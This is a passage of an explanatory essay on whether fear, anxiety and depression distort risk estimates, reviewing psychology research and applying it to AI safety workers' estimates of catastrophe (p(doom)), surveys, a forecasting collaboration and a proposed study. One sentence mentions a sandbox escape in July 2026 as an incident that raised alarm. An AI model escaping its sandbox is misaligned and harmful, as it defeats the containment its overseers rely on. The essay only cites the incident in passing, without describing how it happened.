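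In a larger replication, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Emir Efendić and colleagues again found that people who saw more risk saw less benefit. But telling people that the benefits were low did not make the risks look higher. This makes it harder to explain alarm with the affect heuristic, because dislike should raise risk estimates as easily as liking lowers them. The experimental results could also come from reasoning without emotion. A person who hears that a power source is extremely useful might infer that engineers have had good reason to make it safe.

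### When feelings and probabilities disagree

Older theories of decision-making treated emotion mainly as something to predict. A person choosing between two holidays would consider how disappointed she would be if it rained. George Loewenstein and colleagues argued in *Risk as feelings* (2001) that what people feel while deciding also matters, and that it often differs from their own assessment of the risk. Someone who is terrified of flying may know the accident statistics and still take the train.

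The volunteers in the shock experiment described earlier likewise gave up money to leave even when they judged a shock less likely, so asking them for a probability would not have shown how fear affected their decisions.

Feelings respond to some things that should not affect a probability, such as how vividly a person can picture the outcome, and they can respond weakly to the probability itself. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid either a painful but harmless electric shock or the loss of $20. The median answers were as follows:

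| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid the shock | To avoid losing $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7 | $1 |
| 99% | $10 | $18 |

The expected loss of money (probability times amount) is $0.20 at 1% and $19.80 at 99%, so people's answers about money roughly matched the odds. For the shock, a risk 99 times as large raised the price by less than half. Rottenstreich and Hsee suggest that people picture the shock and react to the picture, which looks much the same at 1% as at 99%.

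Participants knew the odds, so they weren't overestimating them. Nor were they simply too cautious, because they offered less to avoid a near-certain shock than to avoid a near-certain loss of $20. If strong feelings generally work this way, a frightened person will react too much to a remote danger and too little to news that the danger has doubled or halved. For example, someone who learns that her chance of a hereditary disease is 10% rather than 20% may feel hardly any relief.

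But emotion may not be the reason. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, pointed out that $20 is easy to multiply by a probability because it is a number, while a shock is not. They found similar insensitivity to probability with outcomes that were neither money nor especially emotional. So part of the difference in the table is probably due to the arithmetic being easier with money, which would affect calm people too.

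### Fear and anger after September 11

Appraisal theory predicts that anger will not raise risk estimates as much as fear does, even though both are unpleasant, because the two emotions come with different beliefs. A frightened person feels uncertain about what will happen and unable to control it, while an angry person feels sure of what happened and more able to do something about it.

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner tested this prediction in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). Fearful people made pessimistic risk estimates and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and took more risks. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. The pattern appeared both in people prone to fear or anger and in people whom the researchers had just made afraid or angry. In *Focusing on appraisals*, Lu, Xie and Zhang (2013) likewise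 found that fear made driving seem more dangerous and anger made it seem less dangerous. They concluded from three further studies that the beliefs accompanying each emotion accounted for these effects.

The best-known test took place in November 2001, two months after the terrorist attacks on the United States. For *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, Lerner and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. They randomly assigned participants to tasks meant to bring out particular emotions about the attacks, such as writing about what made them most afraid or most angry. Participants then estimated the chances of various events in the coming year.

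The frightened participants saw more risk and planned more precautions than the angry ones. Emotions people had before the experiment showed the same pattern. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion statistically explained 60–80% of this gap. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reports that people who were mainly angry supported tougher policies than people who were mainly afraid.

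The experiment is valuable because it used a representative sample and a real danger that people were worried about. Its main weakness is that it compared frightened people with angry ones. If the frightened group estimates a 50% risk and the angry group 40%, fear may have added ten points, anger may have removed ten, or each may account for half the difference. Only a comparison with people in a neutral mood can distinguish these possibilities.

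*More Afraid Than We Should Be* (The Washington Post, 2003) reports that Americans on average put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. Even 20% of the country's roughly 285 million people would be about 57 million. Lerner called this an overwhelming overestimation.

The two averages also contradict each other. In a representative sample, the mean of everyone's own risk is the average American's risk, so the two answers should match. People evidently believed they were much safer than everyone else, even while they were badly frightened. The estimates were too high, but they don't show how much fear contributed, because nobody asked the same people before the attacks. Fischhoff, one of Lerner's co-authors, notes elsewhere that even experts poorly understood what determined the risk of terrorism. People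 with no good information might have guessed badly even if they hadn't been afraid.

### How large is the effect?

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 68 samples, with 9,544 participants. A positive result meant that more fearful people took fewer risks or judged risks to be greater. The average correlation was 0.22, which is small to moderate. Only nine of the 136 results were negative, and four of those were statistically significant.

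The 43 results on how likely people thought an event was had an average correlation of 0.17. For two groups of equal size, the formula 2r / √(1 − r²) converts this to a difference between averages of about 0.35 times the typical spread of people's answers. The average person in the fearful group would then give a higher estimate than about 64% of the calm group, compared with 50% if fear had no effect. Seeing one person's estimate would barely help a reader guess which group that person was in.

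Fear affected estimates of risk more consistently than it affected risky decisions. The average effects were similar, but results had a spread of 0.12 for estimates and 0.27 for decisions. In the studies of decisions, fear had a larger effect when participants could win real money or something else tangible (a correlation of about 0.30) than when the rewards were hypothetical (0.14). Experiments with hypothetical rewards may therefore understate how cautious a frightened person would be with real ones.

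These results concern fear unrelated to the risk being judged, such as fear from a film clip watched before a gamble. Wake and colleagues left out studies that only asked people how much they feared a particular event, such as a terrorist attack or cancer. A person may fear cancer because she has good reason to expect it, so a correlation between her fear and her risk estimate would be weak evidence of bias. The analysis may understate the effect of fear of the danger itself, which people can't dismiss as irrelevant when they notice its source.

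More intense fear did not clearly affect judgment more. Across 53 comparisons, the difference in fear between groups had a correlation of only 0.11 with the difference in their judgments. With so few comparisons, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.37, so a modest relationship is possible, but it isn't safe to assume that doubling the fear doubles the bias.

The meta-analysis also supports appraisal theory less than the original experiments did. If anger lowers risk estimates, fearful people should differ more from angry people than from people in a neutral mood. But the average correlation was 0.13 in the comparisons with anger and 0.25 in those with a neutral mood. The difference could be chance because only 15 results used anger, but there was no sign of the larger gap that the theory predicts. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) reports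 three experiments in which anger made men, but not women, take more risks. Overall, the evidence that fear raises risk estimates is better than the evidence that anger lowers them.

Selective publication may also have inflated the estimate. Wake and colleagues calculated that it would take 10,264 unpublished studies with no effect to make their average statistically insignificant, and the pattern of significant results gave little sign that researchers had massaged their data. These checks suggest that the effect isn't zero, but it could still be smaller than 0.22, because a preference for striking results among journals can make a real effect look larger than it is.

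### Brief fear and lasting anxiety

In Wake and colleagues' analysis, lasting anxiety was mostly no more strongly related to judgment than brief fear, even though anxiety can persist for decades and the fear from a film fades within hours. The average correlation was 0.15 for fear that experimenters had induced and 0.16 for differences in anxiety among people without a disorder.

The average was about twice as large, 0.33, in studies that compared people with and without an anxiety disorder. Most of the patients had generalised anxiety disorder, social phobia or panic disorder. But there were only 19 such results, and they ranged from −0.15 to 0.84. Most studies also put several disorders in one group, so it isn't clear which patients account for the difference.

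Everyday risk-taking seems even less closely related to ordinary anxiety. Hurd, Price and De Jesus (2024), in *Trait Anxiety and Domain-Specific Risk Taking*, combined ten samples of people who had rated how likely they were to take various risks. Anxious people reported being only slightly less likely to take them (a correlation of −0.04). The correlation was somewhat stronger for social risks (−0.15) and recreational ones (−0.12). Wake and colleagues had used the same questionnaire and found a much larger average effect, equivalent to about −0.22, but from only two samples. The effect almost disappeared with more data, which is a reason to be careful with any other figure in Wake and colleagues' analysis that rests on a handful of studies.

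Anxious people's pessimism may also be mostly about themselves. In *Cognitive Processes in Anxiety* (1983), Gillian Butler and Andrew Mathews asked anxious patients and others how likely various unpleasant events were. The patients gave higher estimates, particularly for events that would happen to them. The study is old and its groups were small, but the difference makes sense. Someone who worries about being mugged pictures it happening on her own street, and has no equally vivid picture of the national crime figures. If so, anxiety would distort people's estimates of their own risk more than their estimates of how often something happens in general.

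Patients' higher estimates may be accurate, though. Someone with panic disorder really is more likely than other people to have to leave a cinema halfway through a film. To show a bias, researchers have to compare people's predictions with what happens to them.

### Are sad people more realistic?

Research on depression has long compared people's judgments with reality. In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students how much control pressing a button gave them over a green light. When the button did nothing, depressed students were better at noticing, while the others thought they had some control. The idea that depression removes a flattering illusion became known as depressive realism.

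Later researchers couldn't reproduce the finding. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* describes a replication by Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues with 246 people recruited online and 134 students. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose whether to press a button and then saw whether a light came on. In two versions of the task the button had no effect, and the light came on in a quarter of rounds in one version and three-quarters in the other. In a third version the button gave people some control over the light.

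Depression made little difference to how much control the students thought they had. In the online group, the more depressed participants overestimated their control, the opposite of the original result. The researchers suspect anxiety was responsible. Depressed participants were also no better at predicting their own scores on an intelligence test.

*Depression and accuracy of judgment*, by Yeung, Lam and Chan, combined 151 samples totaling 33,043 people. Depressed people were slightly less accurate, by 0.09 times the typical spread of scores, which is too small a difference to notice in any one person. A forecaster's depression is therefore not a good reason to trust their forecast either more or less.

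Many of these laboratory tasks are artificial, but studies of real events also give no support to depressive realism. In *Depression and forecast accuracy*, Jain, Bearden and Filipowicz (2013) asked people to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes at the 2010 football World Cup. More depressed forecasters were less accurate, mainly because they neglected base rates (how often such outcomes generally happen). Their estimates were furthest off when the base rate was low. If teams of a certain standard reach the final 3% of the time, for example, a forecaster can guess at most 3 percentage points too low but up to 97 too high. Neglecting base rates is therefore especially likely to distort forecasts of rare events.

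Dolan (2026), in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, describes another study, which followed 372 adults who had either many symptoms of depression or very few. Participants estimated the chance of 40 ordinary events in the coming month. Half were pleasant, such as a leisure trip, and half were unpleasant, such as a headache. One and two months later, participants repeated the survey and reported which events had happened. People with many symptoms underestimated how often good things would happen to them, while people with few symptoms overestimated it.

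The pattern was different for bad events. People who were more depressed predicted these less accurately, but their estimates were not consistently too high or too low, so low mood doesn't simply raise every estimate of harm. When a good event made depressed participants more hopeful, they often reversed this change a month later, but when they changed a prediction about a bad event, they tended to keep the new one. The study relied on participants' own reports of what had happened, and depressed people may forget good events.

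The evidence is less clear for judgments about oneself. *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating* asked participants how often they thought others would choose them as a teammate, then recorded how often others did. People with more symptoms of depression started with lower expectations. They were also chosen slightly less often, so some of their pessimism may have been justified, but the correlation was only −0.17 in 66 people, which could easily be chance.

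### When fear makes a risk look smaller

One way to reduce fear is to decide that there is nothing to be afraid of. In a 1986 experiment, John Jemmott, Peter Ditto and Robert Croyle tested students for a made-up enzyme deficiency. Students who were told that they had the deficiency rated it as less serious than the other students did, and were more likely to doubt the test.

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, is meant to predict who will act on a threat and who will avoid or deny it. In the model, people first consider how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems neither serious nor likely to affect them, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they consider whether anything would help and whether they could do it. Those who answer yes to both try to control the danger, while the rest try to control their fear by avoiding the subject,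 denying the threat or deciding that someone is exaggerating it.

Suppose two men read the same frightening leaflet about bowel cancer. One believes doctors can cure it if they find it early, so he books a test. The other watched his father die of it and thinks nothing can be done, so he throws the leaflet away and tells his wife the risk is overblown. A survey would record the second man as unworried, though he may have been more frightened than the first.

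Research on medical tests partly fits this picture. Kellogg Insight's *Take 5* describes work by Chethana Achar and colleagues, who found that fear of learning about a serious illness makes people less likely to use diagnostic tools. In one study, over 400 women read about the same free online calculator of breast cancer risk. Some read that it would help with detection and others that it would help with prevention, which is less frightening. Achar's research suggests that presenting a test as prevention can make people more willing to use it.

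Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease, is a starker example. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of having the gene for it. A genetic test can show whether they have it, but few people at risk take the test. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey, 2013) found that untested people were optimistic about their health and made plans, such as when to retire, as if they didn't have the disease. People can tell a doctor that their risk is 50% and still not plan for it. But people at higher risk were more likely to get tested, so a greater threat does not always lead to more avoidance.

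There is less support for the claim in Witte's model that frightening people who feel helpless backfires. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people who had received messages meant to frighten them into changing their behaviour. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better if they also told people what to do and that they could do it, as the model predicts. But Tannenbaum's team found no circumstances in which the messages backfired, even without that reassurance.

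These experiments may miss the people who avoid threats most, because participants have agreed to read the message and usually finish it, whereas at home they could ignore it. The experiments also mostly measured what people intended or did, and someone can book a test while privately insisting that it will come back clear. Denial and avoidance clearly happen, but there is no good estimate of how much they lower the probabilities that frightened people give, or of how many people respond this way.

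### Reminders of death

Terror management theory makes the more sweeping claim that people protect themselves from the terror of dying by clinging to their culture's values and their self-esteem. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something unpleasant, such as dental pain. The theory predicts that the first group will be harsher towards people who criticise their country.

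Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher (2010) combined 277 experiments on terror management theory and found an average correlation of 0.35. But when 21 laboratories repeated one of the classic experiments with over 2,000 participants in *Many Labs 4* (2022), writing about death had essentially no effect, even in laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers. Supporters of the theory disputed how the project had chosen and excluded participants, and one failed experiment can't refute every result, but the published average is still probably far too high. The theory also mainly concerns people's values and loyalties, so even the original findings would not have shown that thinking about death makes people think a disaster is more likely.

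### What to expect from a frightened person's estimate

The best guess is that fear modestly raises a person's estimate of a risk, by around a third of the typical spread in people's answers. The more people disagree, the more percentage points this adds. Suppose calm people put the chance of a burglary in their street this year at 10% on average, with a typical spread of 6 points. Fear would raise the average to about 12%. If they were estimating the chance of a war, with an average of 40% and a typical spread of 30 points, fear would raise it to about 50%. If the effect stays proportional to the spread, fear can raise estimates most where there is least agreement to check them against, as with p(doom). Researchers have rarely tested whether it does on questions that experts dispute.

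The increase in perceived risk should be easiest to find in quick judgments about one's own chances of harm, and in people with an anxiety disorder. There is less reason to expect it in a forecast someone has spent weeks making about a whole population. People who feel helpless are harder to predict, because some will protect themselves by giving a lower estimate or by not looking for one.

Fear could lead to bad choices even if the estimate is accurate. A frightened investor may sell all her shares at a 5% chance of a crash, stay out of the market when the chance falls to 1%, and stop opening letters from her bank. Checking the accuracy of her estimate would not reveal any of this.

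## Are estimates of AI risk distorted by fear?

No published study appears to have tracked both distress and p(doom) among AI safety workers over time. The available evidence comes from opinion surveys, a forecasting project and studies of the public. It shows how much people disagree about the risk and allows a rough guess at how much of that disagreement fear could explain.

### How far apart are the estimates?

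In February 2026, 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

AI researchers in general give lower estimates. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) uses this survey as a benchmark.

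The leaders estimated the risk of catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war, by 2100, while the researchers estimated the risk from AI alone, with no deadline. The surveys were also more than two years apart, a period of rapid AI progress. The leaders were attending a summit on existential risk, so nearly all of them already thought the subject deserved their time, and the figures include only those who agreed to publication.

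People who answer the same question may have different outcomes in mind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom) and that definitions of "doom" vary. One leader put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, an outcome that might not make the future bad.

Ignorance adds to the spread of risk estimates. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. A person who is asked how confident to be that a star will come up could reasonably say 1/6, because only one star is certain. A person who is asked whether a star could come up could reasonably say 4/6, because as many as four sides may have one. Two calm people with the same information could therefore answer 17% and 67% if they understood a vague question differently.

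In a third survey, few AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk and 10.6% named malicious use. Adding every answer about control, advanced AI, disempowerment or unspecified safety fears would raise the existential risk share to at most 12%.

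But a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues object to probability questions because they treat researchers as if they could foresee the future, and because they hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. That complaint is reasonable, but their own question leaves out everyone's second-biggest worry. Fewer than one in ten of the people they invited responded.

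### How much of the gap could fear explain?

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If fear added 0.3 to a person's log-odds, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would multiply their odds by about 1.35. A calm estimate of 25%, which is odds of 1 to 3 (0.33), would rise to odds of 0.45, or 31%. A calm estimate of 5% would rise to 6.6%.

In log-odds, the leaders' 25% is −1.10 and the researchers' 5% is −2.94, a gap of about 1.85. If fear of this size affected only the leaders, it would explain about a sixth of the gap. To explain all of it, fear would have to multiply the leaders' odds by more than six.

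The assumed 0.3 may be too small. The laboratory studies described earlier suggest that fear raises estimates by about a third of the typical spread in people's answers. The middle half of the leaders' answers ran from 14% to 50%, which implies a typical spread of about 1.35 in log-odds if the answers roughly follow a bell curve. A third of that is 0.45, which would explain about a quarter of the gap.

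Neither figure comes from frightened AI safety workers. Years of fear could distort estimates more than a frightening film clip does, for example by leading someone to read only the most alarming forecasts. They could also distort estimates less, because an expert has time to notice the fear and correct for it. Still, fear would have to affect estimates much more than it does in the laboratory to be the main reason for the gap.

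### Arguments, selection and peers

Arguments can change people's estimates. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk at Harvard and answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physicist there. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and matched 89 people's answers. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

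The talk may also have frightened people. The survey covered probability, confidence and priorities, but not emotions, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the alarm they caused. Some of the audience may also have felt pressure to agree. But before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave about the same estimates as newcomers. If years of exposure built up fear and fear raised estimates, the experts' estimates should have been higher. This is only weak evidence that fear didn't raise estimates, because there were so few experts and everyone had chosen to attend.

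Randomized experiments have the same difficulty. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about them, but people remained more worried about present harms such as bias and job losses. Headlines can inform people as well as alarm them, so someone who reads that scientists expect a disaster may become more concerned simply because scientists usually know more than she does.

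Selection could produce a large gap even if neither fear nor new arguments changed anyone's mind. Suppose 800 AI researchers think the risk is 5% and 200 think it is 25%. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second move into AI safety, the field gains eight people who say 5% and 20 who say 25%. Its median estimate would be 25%, five times the median among the researchers it recruited from. People leaving the field could shift its average in the same way.

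People may also differ in how well they can face the subject. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that most people avoid or dismiss messages about extinction because they remind them of death, and that AI safety workers are unusual in being able to engage with them. If so, the field selects people who can think about extinction, and some low estimates among the public come from people who avoid the subject. However, the argument relies on terror management theory, which has replicated poorly. In the team's own test with 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising the public, but this doesn't show that people avoided or dismissed the message, because they may have believed it without being mobilised.

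*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the most thorough attempt to find out why people disagree about the risk. The participants were 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median sceptic spent 80. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the project's arguments.

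The final gap was about 5.3 in log-odds, so an effect of 0.3 would explain only about an eighteenth of it. Misunderstanding doesn't explain much either, because each side could summarise the other's case well. The groups disagreed about many events that might happen by 2030, but those disagreements did not account for most of the gap. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions that Rosenberg and colleagues found would close only about 5% of the gap.

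A more important difference was how fast the two groups expected the world to change. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also put more trust in long theoretical arguments.

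The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, compared with 40% from the concerned group. It may be easier to accept a catastrophe that is centuries away than one that would kill one's own children, but the project did not test this.

For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether people they respected would change their minds. The sceptics looked to other superforecasters, and the concerned group to leading alignment researchers. Following well-informed colleagues is often sensible, but if ten colleagues rely on the same eleventh person, their agreement adds little evidence, and an error in that person's estimate can spread to everyone.

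### Are worriers more pessimistic about AI?

People who worry more in general tend to dislike AI more. In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 American adults about their personality, loneliness and views of AI. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people with higher neuroticism or loneliness had less favourable views of AI's effect on society. Most participants disagreed with pessimistic statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". PsyPost's *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* describes another study, in which people prone to worry saw AI more negatively in both a British and an Arab sample.

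This doesn't show that neurotic people give higher probabilities. Someone who worries about everything will tend to agree with a statement that begins "I worry", even if she thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely. The link between attitudes to AI and distress may also be weak. A team that developed a 16-item scale of these attitudes found that both positive and negative attitudes had at most a weak relationship with psychological distress.

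Some people expect the world to end regardless of the specific threat. DW reports that Matthew Billet's research found that about one in three Americans considers the apocalypse personal and imminent. People who expected the world to end in their lifetime saw climate change, pandemics and AI all as more severe risks than other people did. Some expected a divine or cosmic cause, so their view of AI risk may depend little on the technology itself.

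Researchers could ask AI safety workers the same questions about other risks. If those with a high p(doom) also overestimated the risk of asteroids, plane crashes and house fires, a gloomy temperament or general fear would be a likely cause. If they were pessimistic only about AI, their reading or colleagues would be more likely causes. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed possible personality differences between their groups, but these concerned conscientiousness and openness to new ideas rather than anxiety.

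### Is the sense of doom partly emotional?

The best-known argument that fear distorts estimates of AI risk comes from Valentine, a longtime member of LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) argues that some people who warn of doom carry pain from before they could talk and, because they don't remember its cause, experience it as a fact about the world. In Valentine's view, when such people meet, they confirm one another's horror without comforting each other, and the danger seems to grow. Valentine compares this to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever.

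Valentine accepts that AI may be dangerous but suspects that people are exaggerating a real problem. In the post, Valentine proposes that if disaster still feels imminent in 2028, much as it did in mid-2025, the community should pause and ask whether emotion is distorting its view.

A prominent reply was that 2028 is too early, because most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that it arrives by 2028 and an 80% chance that it arrives by 2037. If it hasn't arrived by 2028, her estimate for 2037 should fall only to 75% (60 of the remaining 80 percentage points), so being alive and well in 2028 would hardly count against her forecast.

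Forecasts sometimes shift to later, more comforting dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario AI 2027, wrote in the discussion that his timelines had lengthened by about a year over the previous year, and that this was a relief. Valentine would expect this sort of postponement, but an honest forecaster would also make it after finding that his estimate was a year too early.

An incident such as the sandbox escape of July 2026 makes the danger feel closer to people whether their view of the risk is distorted or accurate, so their growing alarm doesn't show which kind of view they have.

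Some commenters accused Valentine of Bulverism, which means explaining why an opponent believes something instead of showing that it is wrong. One noted that the danger of building a superintelligence doesn't depend on whether the researchers warning about it were held as babies. Many of those researchers have nothing to do with LessWrong. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and they are unlikely to all have the same childhood trauma. Valentine replied that the trauma story was only an example of a broader claim, that frightening predictions spread more easily because they are frightening.

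That broader claim is more plausible, and it doesn't depend on anyone having been neglected as a baby. But it is more useful for explaining which predictions become famous than for judging who is right, because it would also apply to a frightening prediction that was true.

Another commenter pointed out that terror and danger can occur together. Valentine had contrasted a world heading for disaster with one onto which people project their terror. But people may be terrified or calm whether or not the world is heading for disaster, which makes four possibilities. Finding that people are terrified rules out only the two in which they are calm.

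Emotion could even raise p(doom) without causing distress, and a survey that measured only fear would miss this. One commenter suggested that apocalyptic beliefs give people an excuse not to deal with unpaid bills and dirty dishes. Such a person would have a high p(doom) and feel better for it. Another commenter thought that a shared worry drew people together and that they then found it hard to leave the group.

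In the most useful reply, a commenter thought that some people in the community focus on whatever is emotionally gripping, such as the date when AI will surpass humans, even when it matters less for what to do, while others work on dry problems such as how to interpret the inside of a neural network. The commenter guessed that the first group was the majority. But that date also affects which projects can finish in time, so an interest in it doesn't prove that someone is frightened.

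### Why the origin of a belief doesn't refute it

A frightened researcher may find a real flaw in an AI company's safety plan because she can't stop thinking about the plan. The flaw exists regardless of how she felt when she found it, and other people can check it for themselves.

An AI safety worker's fear matters more if she gives only a number, such as 60%, without her reasoning. Nobody can check how she reached it, so its value depends on how reliable she is. If frightened people had a record of guessing too high, it would be reasonable to lower her estimate, but not to zero, and a calm person's estimate might need correcting too.

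Optimism can distort judgment too. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* measured how far 543 people tended to be overly optimistic about AI's benefits by neglecting its dangers. This tendency was related to personality, and was generally stronger in people who felt in control of their own lives. The measure overlapped strongly with simple questions about liking or disliking AI, so it may partly reflect general support for AI.

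People who build AI for a living have an incentive to think it is safe. An engineer who decides that her work could kill everyone may have to give up her salary and shares, and may think less of herself. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI. This could be self-interest, but these researchers may also know more about the systems, or have joined a company because they were already optimistic.

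AI safety workers have motives of their own. A commenter on the forecasting project argued that if they are right, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. That difference in incentives is a fair reason to scrutinise the concerned group. But superforecasters also have reputations for caution to protect, and their assumption that the world changes slowly can be wrong. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up to an earlier tournament found that both experts and superforecasters had greatly underestimated near-term AI progress. The superforecasters had put the chance of benchmark results that later occurred at only 9.7%. Faster progress doesn't prove greater danger, but fear would not be expected to make forecasters underestimate progress.

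The log-odds example can also include bias in the other direction. Suppose fear adds 0.3 to the log-odds of the safety leaders' estimates and comfort subtracts 0.3 from the log-odds of the other researchers' estimates. Removing both biases would turn 25% into 20% and 5% into 6.6%, so the two groups' estimates would still differ by a factor of three.

### A study that could separate the explanations

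A study of whether fear distorts estimates of AI risk would need to start before people join the field. It could recruit applicants to training fellowships, including those who are rejected, along with new employees of AI companies and academics who work on AI. Every three months, participants would rate their fear, hopelessness and general anxiety on separate scales, and give a probability for one precisely defined AI catastrophe. They would also estimate several unrelated risks, say what they think their colleagues believe, and list any evidence that has changed their minds. The researchers would keep surveying participants who leave the field.

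Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Main cause of high estimates | What the study should find |
|---|---|
| Arguments and evidence | Estimates move after relevant news, in both directions, and mostly for AI |
| Selection | Future AI safety workers give high estimates before they join, and change little afterwards |
| Peers | Estimates drift towards the average of a new team |
| Temperament | Anxious people give steadily higher estimates for many risks |
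| Fear | Estimates rise after distress rises, even if the distress came from something unrelated, such as a divorce |

Real people would probably show several of these patterns at once. News about AI can also change both fear and estimates on the same day, so the study would still need an experiment. One of Valentine's commenters suggested measuring people's mood before and after they become convinced of the danger, and checking whether taking up a mental health practice changes their beliefs. Researchers could randomly offer half of a group of distressed workers a treatment that doesn't discuss whether AI is dangerous, and offer it to the rest six months later. If p(doom) fell along with distress, fear had probably been raising the estimates, but if only distress fell, the estimates would seem to be based on something else.

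Participants should also forecast whether particular events, such as specific test results or security incidents, will happen within a year. Without these forecasts, a fall in p(doom) after treatment would show that emotion affects estimates, but not whether the calmer estimate was more accurate.

The experiment would be difficult in such a small field. If estimates had a typical standard deviation of 1.35 in log-odds, an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.3 would require roughly 320 people in each group. Together, the two groups would include more than half of the full-time workers at dedicated organisations. Adjusting for each person's earlier estimate would cut this to about 120 in each group if earlier and later estimates correlated at 0.8. Testing a treatment that removed only half the fear would take four times as many people. Researchers might therefore do better to start with people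 distressed about climate change, who are far more numerous, and see whether treating them changes their forecasts.

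## Does chronic stress make decisions worse?

How a decision turns out depends partly on luck. A drunk driver who gets home safely still decided badly. To judge a decision, researchers have to look at what the person knew at the time and how they chose: whether they considered the alternatives, used the evidence, weighed the long-term effects and changed course when they learned they were wrong. Outcomes are an especially poor guide in AI safety, because a researcher may never find out whether their choice of project made a catastrophe less likely.

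Nobody seems to have measured decision quality in AI safety workers. The nearest evidence comes from volunteers put under stress for a few minutes, patients with burnout, and groups running imaginary companies.

### Small gaps in cognitive tests

Two meta-analyses cover experiments that put people under brief stress. *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) covers choices such as gambles. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) covers abilities needed for planning, including working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and cognitive flexibility (switching to a new rule or way of thinking). Tim Moran's *Anxiety and Working Memory Capacity* (2016) combined studies of 22,061 people, mostly comparing people's ratings of their own anxiety with their test scores. *Cognitive function in clinical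 burnout* (2021) compared 649 healthy people with 730 people whose burnout was severe enough to need treatment.

| Comparison | Evidence | Average gap (in standard deviations) | Share of the comparison group who outperform the average affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief stress and decisions (Starcke and Brand) | 32 datasets | 0.17 | 57% |
| Brief stress and working memory (Shields and colleagues) | 34 studies | 0.20 | 58% |
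| Brief stress and cognitive flexibility (Shields and colleagues) | 6 studies | 0.30 | 62% |
| Anxiety and working memory (Moran) | 177 samples | 0.33 | 63% |
| Clinical burnout and all cognitive tests (*Cognitive function in clinical burnout*) | 17 studies | 0.34 | 63% |

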